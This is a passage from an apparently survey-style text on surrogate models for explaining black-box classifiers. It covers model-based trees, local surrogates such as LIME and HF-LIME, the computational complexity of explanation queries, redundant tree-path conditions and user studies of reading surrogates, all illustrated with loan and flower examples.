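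On real data, the fidelity of purely additive surrogates varied widely. For a network trained on credit data from the scoring company FICO, the spline surrogate's error was 0.14 in log-odds, or less than four percentage points for an applicant whose predicted probability is near 50%. For a network trained on the Magic dataset, the error was 1.75, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 85%. For a network that predicted bicycle rentals, the surrogate's error in imitating the network was 0.92, more than twice the network's own error of 0.38 in predicting rentals.

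FICO had listed 16 features whose effect should always go in one direction. Tan and colleagues found that 15 of the credit surrogate's curves went in the expected direction, but the curve for months since the most recent account was opened rose instead of falling. When they varied this feature directly in the network, the prediction rose for 70% of applicants. The curve therefore matched the direction of the network's response for most applicants, but a single curve for all applicants couldn't show that the other 30% were different.

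A later version of the paper, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), reports that trees and other surrogates that model interactions explicitly tended to be more accurate than the best additive ones. But in a user study, machine-learning practitioners made better use of the additive surrogates.

### How model-based trees handle interactions

A model-based tree can represent an interaction by splitting on one of the features and giving the other a different weight in each leaf. For the guarantor and the savings account, one split on the guarantor is enough. The savings account then has a positive weight in the leaf for applicants without a guarantor and a negative weight in the leaf for applicants with one.

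Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms that build such trees. All four fit a linear model to the inputs in a node, choose a split, and repeat this in the two new nodes. They differ in how they choose the split:

- SLIM tries every split on every feature and keeps the one whose two linear models have the smallest total error.
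- GUIDE looks at whether the linear model's predictions are too high or too low, and tests whether this is related to any feature or pair of features. It then searches for the best threshold on the feature it has selected.
- MOB tests whether the linear model's weights would change along each feature, picks the feature with the strongest evidence of change, and searches for the best threshold.
- CTree also tests for changing weights, but with a test that is better at detecting gradual changes than abrupt ones, and it chooses the threshold with a test too.

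SLIM and GUIDE stop splitting when a split improves the fit by less than a set fraction, and MOB and CTree stop when no test is statistically significant. The leaves of MOB and CTree were linear models here, whereas they were constants in the comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues.

This was a regression study. An analyst could fit the same kinds of tree to a classifier's probabilities or log-odds, but would have to measure their fidelity again.

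Herbinger and colleagues simulated three settings. The smooth setting contained a product of two numerical features. In the categorical setting, the effect of a numerical feature differed between four groups. The mixed setting had interactions of both kinds. For each setting, they trained two black boxes on 1,000 points and generated another 500 for testing. One black box was XGBoost, which combines many small trees, and the other was a simpler statistical model that included the interactions. They repeated everything 100 times and tried three stopping thresholds for each algorithm.

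### Fidelity against leaves in the smooth setting

The smooth formula was $x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$ plus a little noise, with all three features between −1 and 1. When SLIM imitated XGBoost, the three stopping thresholds gave these averages on test data:

| Average number of leaves | R² |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.963 |
| 7.3 | 0.981 |
| 14.3 | 0.991 |

These gains follow from the formula, whose three terms have variances of 1/3, 16/3 and 1. A single linear model captures the first two terms but misses the product, so its R² against the formula is 0.85. If a tree splits the range of $x_3$ in half, the linear models in its two leaves miss only a quarter as much variance, and R² rises to 0.963. Each further doubling of the leaves can divide the missed variance by four again, so four leaves could reach 0.991 and sixteen 0.999.

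SLIM came very close to this when it imitated the simpler black box, scoring 0.963 with about two leaves and 0.999 with about 16. With XGBoost it levelled off lower, probably because XGBoost's predictions change in small steps and follow some of the noise in the data. The middle row of the table is less informative than it looks, because it averages over trees with two to 14 leaves.

The first split raises R² by about 11 percentage points, and the next twelve leaves together add fewer than three. Many users would be better off with the two-leaf tree. An additive model with one interaction term would do better still, because the interaction, $3x_2x_3$, is a single product. For smooth interactions, Herbinger and colleagues themselves recommend at least comparing model-based trees with GA2M or compboost, another global method.

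Leaf counts around 15 also partly reflect the design of the experiment. Each leaf had to contain at least 50 of the 1,000 training points, so no tree could have more than 20 leaves. The thesis behind the paper, *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023), repeated the smooth setting with 5,000 training points. At the same threshold, SLIM's trees grew from 14 leaves to 49, while R² rose only from 0.991 to 0.997.

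### When the groups are distinct

In the categorical setting, the effect of $x_2$ was −8, 0, 8 or 16 per unit, depending on a yes/no feature $x_3$ and on whether $x_1$ was above its average. A tree that splits on $x_3$ and $x_1$ needs only four leaves. The next table combines results from the paper and the thesis for trees that imitated XGBoost, with the threshold of 0.05 for all four algorithms. Each cell gives the average number of leaves and the R² on test data.

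| Algorithm | Smooth | Categorical | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 leaves, 0.991 | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.8 leaves, 0.976 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 leaves, 0.991 | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.5 leaves, 0.976 |
| MOB | 12.9 leaves, 0.991 | 14.6 leaves, 0.977 | 14.9 leaves, 0.975 |
| CTree | 14.1 leaves, 0.990 | 13.5 leaves, 0.956 | 15.1 leaves, 0.974 |

SLIM and GUIDE found the four groups. MOB and CTree mostly split on $x_2$, the feature whose effect changes, instead of the features that determine how it changes. These splits don't separate the groups, so MOB and CTree needed more than three times as many leaves and still had lower fidelity. All four algorithms search the same family of models, so a poor result from one doesn't prove that the family is unsuitable.

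The other black box in this setting was an additive model with smooth interaction surfaces. It fitted the same data well but smoothed over the sudden changes between groups. SLIM needed an average of 8.6 leaves to imitate it, instead of four, and used 28 with 5,000 training points. Even if an analyst knows that the data contain four clear groups, four leaves may not be enough, because the black box may have blurred the groups.

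### Stability and recommendations

A tree is hard to rely on if a slightly different sample would have produced a different one. Herbinger and colleagues compared trees from different repetitions using the Rand index, the share of input pairs that both trees place in the same leaf or both place in different leaves. They only compared trees with the same number of leaves, because the number of leaves affects the index.

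In the smooth setting, MOB and CTree produced more stable trees than SLIM and GUIDE when imitating XGBoost with few leaves. The difference shrank as the trees grew and did not appear for the simpler black box. SLIM's trees also varied more in size at the 0.05 threshold, from 8 to 17 leaves, compared with 11 to 15 for MOB. In the mixed setting, MOB and CTree were again more stable on average. But in the categorical setting, SLIM and GUIDE always produced trees with four leaves when imitating XGBoost, while the sizes of the other trees varied a lot.

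Loibl traced some of SLIM's and GUIDE's instability to their stopping rule. Sometimes splitting a large node fell just short of the required improvement, so the algorithm left nearly half of the inputs in one leaf while it kept splitting the rest. Herbinger and colleagues suggest tuning the threshold, or growing a large tree and then pruning it.

They recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding distinct groups, especially when the data have many categorical features with few values. For smooth interactions between numerical features, they recommend MOB or CTree, if the analyst wants a model-based tree at all. They also recommend MOB when the analyst knows in advance which features should define the groups and which should go into the linear models, since it was designed for that case.

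These recommendations are based on formulas with three or four features and on black boxes that were given the right interactions. Herbinger and colleagues leave more complex scenarios and real data to future work.

### Curves in the leaves

If a feature's effect is curved, a tree with linear leaves has to split on that feature just to follow the curve. Loibl tested this with a formula with two curved effects and two interactions. SLIM imitated XGBoost with four kinds of model in its leaves, and stopped splitting a node once the node's R² passed 0.9.

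| Model in each leaf | Average number of leaves | R² on test data | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.8 | 0.902 | 56 seconds |
| Quadratic, with a penalty on size | 3.6 | 0.915 | 35 seconds |
| Simple splines | 1.9 | 0.930 | 11 seconds |
| Smoothed additive model | 1.9 | 0.929 | 385 seconds |

In the trees with linear leaves, 61% of the splits, weighted by the number of inputs they divided, were on features with a curved effect and no interaction. A reader could easily mistake these splits for signs that the black box treats different groups differently. Using splines in the leaves removed these splits and took the least time. Each leaf then has a graph for each feature instead of a weight, so two spline leaves contain more to read than two linear leaves, though probably much less than 20 linear leaves.

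Loibl also applied the four algorithms to a black box that calculated the present value of benefits for a fictitious life-insurance tariff from sex, age and contract length. A single linear model already had an R² of 0.985. SLIM, with eight linear leaves, raised this to 0.999 and reduced the largest error for any contract from 0.065 to 0.021. CTree, also with eight leaves, reached 0.995 with a largest error of 0.043. Loibl considers the largest error particularly important because strict rules forbid insurers from disadvantaging any individual. These figures come from the data used for fitting, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

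### Richer surrogates around one input

A black box can also be too irregular for a linear surrogate to imitate, even in a small neighbourhood. In *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, Lahiri and Edakunni (2020) replaced LIME's linear model with a model-based tree. To compare surrogate families without differences in sampling, they generated 500 neighbours of each input with LIME's sampler and fitted three surrogates to them. They measured how often each surrogate's labels matched those of the black box, a random forest, and averaged the results over 25 inputs per dataset.

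| Dataset | Linear model, as in LIME | Decision tree, as in LORE | Model-based tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 89% | 90% | 98% |
| Breast cancer | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Banknotes | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Diabetes | 90% | 97% | 97% |

The model-based tree also did better than the linear model on three regression datasets. On forest fires, for example, its error was 0.56 standard deviations of the black box's outputs, compared with 0.83 for the linear model. The regression comparison did not include LORE's tree because it only handles classes.

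Some of the advantage probably comes from memorisation, because Lahiri and Edakunni tested each surrogate on the same points they used to fit it. A model-based tree with 16 leaves, the most their depth limit allowed, would have only about 31 points to fit each leaf's logistic regression.

In a second experiment, Lahiri and Edakunni tested each surrogate on neighbours from a sampler it had not been fitted to, which gives some idea of how it behaves on other points. They fitted the model-based tree to neighbours from a neural network that learns to generate realistic records, and tested it on LIME's neighbours. Its fidelity on the four classification datasets fell from 98–99% to between 62% and 81%. The linear model, fitted to LIME's neighbours and tested on the realistic ones, did better on three of the four datasets, with 72% to 97%. On the forest fires dataset, the model-based tree's error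 rose from 0.55 to 14.29 standard deviations, while the linear model's rose from 0.83 to 1.17.

Lahiri and Edakunni blame the noise in LIME's samples. But LIME's samples also spread more widely, and flexible surrogates are more likely to go badly wrong outside the region they were fitted to, so the two tests aren't equally hard. Anyone who uses a more flexible local surrogate should tell readers where it stops being reliable.

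When Lahiri and Edakunni ran the complete systems, each with its own sampler, LORE had the highest fidelity, at 99% on German credit, COMPAS and census data, compared with 95–97% for the model-based tree and 87–88% for LIME. This doesn't show that trees with constant leaves are better surrogates, because the systems also used different neighbourhoods.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) better separates the effect of the surrogate family from the effect of the sampling. Its method, HF-LIME, fits a sum of "hinges", which are lines that bend at a threshold. A hinge for debt might be zero up to 30% and then fall by a fixed amount for each further percentage point. The surrogate can also multiply hinges to represent interactions. HF-LIME draws its samples directly from a ball around the input, as does LEMON, an earlier method that fits a linear model. The difference between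 LEMON and HF-LIME therefore comes from the surrogate family, while the difference between LIME and LEMON comes from the sampling.

Shrestha and colleagues tested the three methods on five datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease), with three types of black box and six neighbourhood widths. They measured the root-mean-square difference in probability on 50,000 new samples around each input. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. Changing the sampler helped at least as much as changing the surrogate family. However, the test put LIME at a disadvantage, because its samples came from the same kind of ball as LEMON's training samples.

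The benefit of hinges depended heavily on the black box. These are the errors at LIME's default neighbourhood width:

| Dataset | Random forest: LEMON | Random forest: HF-LIME | Neural network: LEMON | Neural network: HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
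| Liver disease | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

Hinges reduced the error by an average of 38% for the random forests but only about 4% for the neural networks, where the linear surrogate was better on breast cancer. Hinges probably help more with forests because a forest's output changes at thresholds, where a hinge can bend. The neural networks were also harder to imitate overall. An error of 0.3 in a probability is too large for most purposes, and on credit and liver disease neither family got far below it.

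## The computation needed to get answers from each kind of surrogate

Some questions about a surrogate may take a lot of work to answer, even if it imitates the bank's black box well and people can read it line by line. Borrower D, who was approved with an income of 30,000 euros, debt of 15% and seven years in the job, might ask whether the low debt and long employment were enough on their own. The analyst can check this quickly in the loan tree. In a set of 40 approval rules, the rule that covers D may mention several other features, and other rules may or may not cover the cases where those features differ. The analyst then has to check that no combination of values for the other features leads to a refusal.

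Computer scientists rate such problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input. The growth is manageable for problems that can be solved in polynomial time. If the time increases with the square of the surrogate's size, for example, doubling the size quadruples the time. Trying every combination of yes/no features takes far longer as features are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Twenty features have about a million combinations, and 60 have about 10¹⁸. No known method solves NP-hard problems, such as finding the smallest tree, in polynomial time in every case.

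### Nine queries and a flower

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) applies this yardstick to nine queries about classifiers with yes/no features. Three explain an output, and six check whether the classifier behaves as expected.

The running example is a classifier that recognises common hollyhocks by four features. A plant counts as a hollyhock if it has deciduous foliage and either heart-shaped leaves or both large flowers and a light green stem.

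We can find a sufficient reason for a plant with all four features by starting with all of them and trying to drop them one at a time. We can drop the stem and the flowers, because deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves still guarantee the output. We can't also drop the leaves, because a plant with deciduous foliage and none of the other features isn't a hollyhock. The foliage has to stay too, so the sufficient reason is deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves. If we had dropped the leaves first, we would have ended up with the foliage, flowers and stem, which is also a sufficient reason because none of the three can be dropped.

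For a counterfactual, change one feature at a time. Only losing the deciduous foliage changes the output.

| Query | Answer for the flower classifier |
|---|---|
| Find a sufficient reason (plant with all four features) | deciduous foliage, heart-shaped leaves |
| List the counterfactuals (same plant) | the plant without deciduous foliage |
| List the minimum-cardinality explanations (same plant) | a plant with only the foliage and the leaves |
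| Count the inputs in a class | 11 of 16 are not hollyhocks |
| List the inputs in a class | five hollyhocks |
| Is a feature mandatory for the class? | deciduous foliage is |
| Is a feature irrelevant? | none is |
| Can gaining a feature ever cost a plant its hollyhock label? | no |
| How far from a typical member can others be? | two features from the plant with all four |

Audemard and colleagues proved that all nine queries are tractable for decision trees. For queries that ask for a list, tractable means that the wait between one item and the next is polynomial, since the list can be very long. None of the nine is tractable for unordered rule sets (formulas in disjunctive normal form, or DNF) or for decision lists (the paper's name for rule lists). By this measure, rule sets are in the same category as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, for which all nine queries are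 also hard.

### Why trees are easier to question

Each input to a tree meets all the conditions on the path to exactly one leaf. To find a counterfactual, a program counts how many conditions the input fails on the path to each leaf with the opposite output. The leaf with the fewest failed conditions gives the smallest change.

A similar search answers the auditor's question of whether a higher income ever counts against an applicant. For every pair of an "approve" leaf and a "refuse" leaf, the program checks whether raising only the income could move an applicant from the first to the second. A tree with 16 leaves has at most 64 such pairs.

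A set of approval rules describes only the approved inputs. To find a counterfactual for an approved person, the program must therefore search for an input that no rule covers.

Audemard and colleagues prove the hardness by a reduction from satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. It asks whether a set of requirements can all be met at once, where each requirement has the form "at least one of these". Take three requirements: *a* or *b*; not *a*, or *c*; not *b*, or not *c*. Now write a rule set that returns "yes" whenever an input breaks one of them:

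- *a* and *b* are both off;
- *a* is on and *c* is off;
- *b* and *c* are both on.

An input gets "no" only if it meets every requirement. Next, we add a new feature *d* and a rule that returns "yes" if all four features are on. The input with all four on now gets "yes" whatever the requirements are. Any counterfactual for it is a solution to the puzzle, such as *a* and *c* on and *b* off. If it has no counterfactual, the requirements contradict each other. A fast method for finding counterfactuals in rule sets would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. Similar constructions work for the other queries, and Audemard and colleagues translate them into rule lists, forests and networks.

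The proof concerns an input that the rules cover. If no rule covers the input, the question is easy to answer, because the program can go through the rules one by one and count the conditions that the input fails. Most people with questions for the bank are refused applicants. If the rules are for approval, "what would change it?" is as quick to answer for them as it is in a tree. It is hard to answer for an approved applicant like D. A rule list can mix rules for both outputs, so the question may be hard to answer for approved and refused applicants alike.

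"Tractable" also means fast relative to the surrogate's size, and trees can be much larger than rule sets. In the example with ten pairs of features, a tree needed at least 1,024 leaves to represent the same function as ten rules. A polynomial-time query on that tree may still take longer than a search through the ten rules.

### A ranking that depends on the query

That comparison leaves out linear models. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared them with free binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin. They also used only yes/no features.

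Suppose a scoring system has four features worth 5, 3, 2 and 1 points and approves applicants with at least 6 points. For an applicant with all four features, we can find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the features by points and adding them from the largest down until the total reaches 6. The first two give 5 + 3 = 8, which guarantees approval even if the other two are missing. We can find the counterfactual by removing features in the same order. Removing the 5-point feature lowers the total from 11 to 6, which is still an approval, and removing the 3-point feature as well lowers it to 3, which is a refusal.

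Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a decision tree is NP-hard. The chosen conditions must rule out every leaf with the opposite output, and finding the fewest that do so resembles the earlier puzzle of covering every road with the fewest police stations.

Counting is easier with a tree than with a linear model, which reverses the earlier ranking. Suppose the auditor wants to know what share of possible applicants the surrogate approves, or what share of those with some given features. Each leaf of a tree covers a known fraction of the feature combinations, so a program only has to add up the fractions for the "approve" leaves. For a linear model, the program has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. The count is 8 out of 16 in the small scoring system, but in general this problem is believed to be even harder than finding a single solution to an NP-hard puzzle.

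Barceló and colleagues found, however, that exact counting is fast when the weights are whole numbers of modest size. A program can process the features one at a time and record how many combinations produce each total. The scoring system above has only 12 possible totals, from 0 to 11. Scoring systems usually have small whole-number weights, so exact counting is usually fast for them. For other linear models, a fast method can approximate the count to any accuracy the user chooses.

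| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Rule set or rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some sufficient reason | fast | fast | hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | hard | fast | hard |
| Counterfactual | fast | fast | hard |
| Share of inputs approved | fast | hard, unless weights are small whole numbers | hard |
| Whether a feature ever matters | fast | hard, unless weights are small whole numbers | hard |

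Ordinary trees and single linear models are both special cases of model-based trees. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for ordinary trees, and computing the count is hard for linear models, so both are hard for model-based trees.

Audemard and colleagues found all nine of their queries tractable for trees, but finding the smallest sufficient reason isn't one of them, so their results don't contradict the second row of the table. They ask for any sufficient reason from which no condition can be dropped, though a different one may be shorter. Their minimum-cardinality explanation is instead an input with the same output, made by switching off as many of the original features as possible. For a plant that has every feature except deciduous foliage, this explanation is a plant with no features, which is also not a hollyhock. The sufficient reason for the same plant is the absence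 of deciduous foliage.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) found that selecting a set of features that is sufficient globally is harder than selecting one that is sufficient for a single input if the surrogate is linear, but easier if it is a tree.

### Additive models

Sorting by importance also works for many additive surrogates. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, showed that a program needs only the highest and lowest values of each feature's curve to work out how far that feature could pull the total towards the other output. It can then sort the features by that amount. Finding those extremes is easy if the feature has only a few possible values or if the curve is a spline. It can be hard if each curve is a neural network or a set of boosted trees and the feature is a finely graded number. Grouping the feature's values into a few ranges before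 fitting solves this, and many additive methods do so anyway.

Establishing whether a feature ever matters is harder. Suppose three features are worth 4 points each, a fourth is worth 1 point, and the threshold is 8. The fourth feature never changes a decision, because it could do so only if the other three added up to 7, and they can only add up to 0, 4, 8 or 12. Someone reading the points table would naturally assume that it matters. Bassan and colleagues proved that detecting such features is hard in general, even if every feature has only a few values.

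Shapley values are a popular way to divide an output among the features by averaging each one's effect over all the orders in which they could be added. They are quick to compute for an additive surrogate's score if the features are independent and have few values or spline curves, but the threshold also makes them hard to compute for the approve-or-refuse label. An analyst who wants importance scores would do better to explain the surrogate's score, if that answers the question people are asking.

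Bassan and colleagues leave interaction terms to future work. These terms are likely to increase the computation needed, because the features no longer contribute separately. Even finding the lowest total of many pairwise terms is NP-hard.

### Needless conditions in a tree's paths

A tree's path can include conditions that the decision doesn't depend on, so skipping the computation and using the path as the explanation can mislead. Borrower D's path in the loan tree has three conditions: debt below 40%, income below 40,000 and at least five years in the job. Read as an explanation, this path suggests that D was approved partly for having a low income. But if D earned more, the tree would still approve the loan, one step earlier. The income condition is on the path only because the tree tests income before years in the job.

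*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives a simple example of a tree path with an unnecessary condition. A tree for "*x₁* or *x₂*" tests *x₁* first, so an input with *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 1 follows a path containing both conditions, although *x₂* = 1 alone is enough to determine the output.

A path in a decision tree can be much longer than the reason it contains. For example, a black box might approve applicants who have both features in at least one of three pairs. Suppose an applicant has one feature from the first pair, one from the second and both from the third. The straightforward tree tests all six features on this applicant's path, although the last two are enough for approval. Izza and colleagues proved that the gap between the length of the path and the length of the reason can grow without limit as the number of pairs grows.

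Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva later gave an even simpler example in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), a function that returns "yes" if at least one of *m* features is on. Whatever order a tree tests the features in, an input with only the last feature on must go through all *m* tests, even though that feature being on is enough to explain the output. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because every exact tree for the function has such a path. They also characterised the trees that have no unnecessary conditions and concluded that such trees are very unlikely in practice.

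In their 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI (limited to depth six) and ITI.

| Average across datasets | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one needless condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Time to remove the needless conditions from a tree | 0.06 seconds | 0.29 seconds |

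The figures vary a lot between datasets. On one about cars, 86% of the Interpretable AI tree's paths had needless conditions, while on one of handwritten digits none did. The second row counts all combinations of feature values equally, including many that never occur, so the share of real people affected could be higher or lower. The trees were trained on true labels rather than a black box's outputs, but the needless conditions come from the structure of trees, which surrogate trees share. Optimising trees to be small doesn't solve the problem either. In the 2022 paper, between 55% and 75% of the paths had needless conditions in published trees that other researchers had optimised this way.

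A simple program can repair this by tentatively dropping each condition on the path in turn. If every leaf with the opposite output still conflicts with at least one of the remaining conditions, the dropped condition stays out; otherwise it goes back. For borrower D, the program checks the loan tree's two "refuse" leaves. One requires debt of 40% or more, and the other requires debt below 40%, income below 40,000 and less than five years in the job.

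- Without the condition on years, the second leaf becomes reachable, so the condition goes back.
- Without the condition on income, D's debt rules out the first leaf and D's years rule out the second, so the condition stays out.
- Without the condition on debt, the first leaf becomes reachable, so the condition goes back.

The result is debt below 40% and at least five years in the job. The path to the second "refuse" leaf also includes a needless condition, debt below 40%, which is an odd reason for a refusal. The repair removes it. So two of the four paths in this small tree needed repair.

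The work for one path grows at most with the square of the tree's size. In practice it takes a fraction of a second (see the table), so there is little justification for presenting raw paths as reasons.

The repaired path is a sufficient reason, but not always the shortest, because the result can depend on the order in which the program drops conditions. Repairing the path also misses reasons that use features the path doesn't test. If a flower tree tested only foliage and leaves before classifying the plant with all four features, repairing that path would never produce the reason made up of foliage, flowers and stem. Izza and colleagues' method can also look for these reasons if it starts from all of the input's features. They also found that, in a tree, each minimal set of features whose change could alter the output corresponds to a leaf with the opposite output. A program can therefore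 list all of these sets in polynomial time, whereas the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

### Rules that depend on other rules

A rule set can also have needless conditions. One of Audemard and colleagues' rule sets for the hollyhock has four rules, and the only one that covers the plant with all four features has a condition on every feature. Foliage and leaves are enough to classify the plant, but only because two other rules cover the plants that have these two features and lack large flowers or a light green stem. The analyst has to combine all three rules to discover this.

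In a rule list, a rule can also leave out conditions that are necessary. Audemard and colleagues' list for the same flower is:

1. If the foliage is deciduous and the leaves are heart-shaped, hollyhock.
2. Else if the foliage is not deciduous, not a hollyhock.
3. Else if the flowers are large and the stem is light green, hollyhock.
4. Else not a hollyhock.

A plant with every feature except heart-shaped leaves gets its output from rule 3, which mentions only flowers and stem. Those two features aren't a sufficient reason for the output, because a plant with the same flowers and stem but without deciduous foliage gets the opposite output from rule 2, which applies first.

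The sufficient reason is foliage, flowers and stem, which differs from rule 3 as written. It also differs from rule 3 plus the reasons why the earlier rules didn't apply. Rule 1 didn't apply because the leaves aren't heart-shaped, and rule 2 didn't because the foliage is deciduous, so adding both reasons to rule 3 gives all four features. The leaf shape is unnecessary because rule 1 would also return "hollyhock" if the leaves were heart-shaped. We can work this out by hand with four rules, but in a long list each earlier rule may have failed for any of several reasons, and the combinations multiply.

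### How much the hardness matters for small surrogates

These results describe worst cases, which Barceló and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their framework. They suggest looking for properties that better capture how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

Surrogates are also meant to be small. If a rule set uses ten yes/no conditions, a program can try all 1,024 combinations in an instant. Numerical features can be enumerated too, because in a tree or rule set all values between two neighbouring thresholds have the same effect. Six features with four thresholds each divide the inputs into 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes. Even a surrogate that nobody could read may be easy to get answers from. For example, a program could check Lal and Mithal's full rule list for the income data on every possible input. Conversely, a list of 30 short rules about the words in a text may mention 60 different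 words, which give too many combinations to try.

One option for such cases is a solver, a program that searches for solutions to satisfiability problems and often succeeds on large ones. Izza and colleagues used one to check their repaired paths. It worked, but for most trees it was at least ten times slower than their own method. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva developed a solver-based method that explains the outputs of rule lists. Audemard and colleagues call for experiments on how hard their queries are in practice.

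So the theory justifies testing the queries on the finished surrogate before promising answers to applicants, especially if the surrogate has dozens of conditions, but it doesn't justify rejecting a rule list with ten rules. With a tree of readable size, the analyst can skip this test for every query in the table except the smallest sufficient reason.

### Rule sets with short reasons for both outputs

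Another option is to restrict the rule sets. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) look for classifiers in which every output, positive or negative, has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features. Trees of depth $k$ have this property because each path tests at most $k$ features.

In a set of up to $k$ rules with up to $k$ conditions each, at most $k$ conditions are enough to explain any decision. Suppose there are three approval rules with three conditions each. An applicant who meets every condition of one rule is approved, and that rule explains the approval. A refused applicant failed at least one condition in each rule, and three such failures, one per rule, guarantee the refusal. A decision tree may need a depth of nine to represent the same rules.

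Cooper and colleagues generalise this to "nested" rule sets, which can have more than $k$ rules. The conditions form a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. Each rule takes up to $k$ conditions in total from one or more rows, always starting at the left end of a row and not skipping any. To explain a refusal, it is sufficient to list the first condition that the applicant fails in each row, which gives at most one condition per row. This works because every rule contains a condition that the applicant fails, so it must also contain the first failed condition in that row.

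Cooper and colleagues define interpretability by the length of the reasons and treat the speed of finding them as a separate question. But when $k$ is small, the reasons are also quick to find. A nested rule set has at most $k^2$ different conditions. With $k = 3$ that is nine, so a program can answer any of the queries by trying at most 512 combinations. With $k = 4$ there are at most 65,536 combinations. Cooper and colleagues also prove that $2k^k$ reasons are enough to explain every possible decision, which is 54 reasons for $k = 3$.

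On 11 datasets, their nested rule sets were about as accurate overall as trees of depth $k$ grown with CART, and they usually had fewer than half as many rules as the trees had leaves. This overstates the difference in size, because the leaves cover both outputs and the rules only one. On the diabetes data, nested rules for the positive class were more accurate than the trees at every $k$ from two to six. But on tic-tac-toe with $k = 6$, the trees reached 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for nested rules that described one class and 79% for rules that described the other. The limit of $k^2$ conditions probably makes nested rules less accurate on problems like tic-tac-toe, where many different lines can win. Cooper and colleagues trained on true labels, so it is still unclear how well nested rules imitate a black box.

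### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A model can also be easy to look at but hard to get answers from because it takes many steps to reach its output. A fuzzy cognitive map is a diagram of concepts joined by arrows. Each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1 that shows how strongly one concept raises or lowers another. People often call these maps transparent because every concept has a name and every arrow has a meaning. To get an output, a program gives the concepts starting values, then repeatedly updates them by adding up the weighted influences on each concept and keeping the result within a fixed range.

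Suppose a map has an arrow from income to approval with a weight of 0.5, one from income to borrowing with a weight of 0.9, and one from borrowing to approval with a weight of −0.8. Income stays at 1, and the other two concepts start at 0. After one update, borrowing is 0.9 and approval is 0.5. After the second, approval is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.22, and it stays there. A higher income ends up lowering approval, even though the arrow from income to approval is positive.

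A reader can trace a fuzzy cognitive map with three arrows by hand. Real maps often have many more arrows, some of which form loops, and their values may take many updates to settle or may never settle. Researchers have therefore built separate modules to explain these maps.

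## The effort of reading a surrogate

A program can compute answers from a surrogate, but a person may still have to read it, for example when a loan officer has to explain a refusal to an applicant. Researchers measure the effort of reading by showing people a small model and asking them questions about it. They count correct answers, and some also record how long people take and how confident they feel.

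### Predicting outputs and changing them

In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and works out the output by hand. In counterfactual simulation, the reader looks for a change to the input that would change the output. Other tasks concern the model as a whole, such as checking whether it ever approves anyone with debt of 40% or more.

People's confidence is a poor measure of how well they understand an explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) warns against confusing what people think they know with what they know. In the *LIMETREE* pilot study, for example, people found LIME easier but answered more questions correctly with the tree.

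A study can score answers against the surrogate or against the black box. With two classes, a reader's answer matches the black box if the surrogate and the reader are both right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel out. Let $f$ be the surrogate's fidelity and $r$ the probability that the reader applies the surrogate correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of answers that match the black box is

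$$fr + (1-f)(1-r).$$

If fidelity $f$ and reading accuracy $r$ are both 90%, the reader matches the black box 82% of the time. Raising fidelity to 97% increases this to 88%, but so does keeping fidelity at 90% and using a format that people read correctly 97% of the time. Because $f$ and $r$ are interchangeable in the formula, extra fidelity is wasted if it makes the surrogate correspondingly harder to read.

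### A tree and a set of weights for the same black box

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of two surrogate families. The black boxes were small neural networks that used six features to classify wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each network had two global surrogates, a decision tree and a linear model. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants would rely less on prior knowledge of wine or mushrooms.

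They first asked 24 students to think aloud while using both surrogates, and identified seven strategies. The table applies these to borrower B, who has an income of 55,000 euros, debt of 45% and six years in the job. The first three strategies are for predicting an output and the other four are for changing it.

| Strategy | Surrogate | What a reader might do for borrower B |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate calculation | weights | roughly add up 55 − 45 + 6 and compare the total with 17 |
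| Feature attribution | weights | weigh the good income against the high debt without doing the sum |
| Tracing the path | tree | see that debt is above 40% and stop at "refuse" |
| Inverse calculation | weights | work out that the total is 1 short and add 1,000 euros of income |
| Inverse feature attribution | weights | raise the income until it seems high enough |
| Threshold crossing | tree | move the debt just below 40% |
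| Availability heuristic | either | repeat a change made for an earlier applicant |

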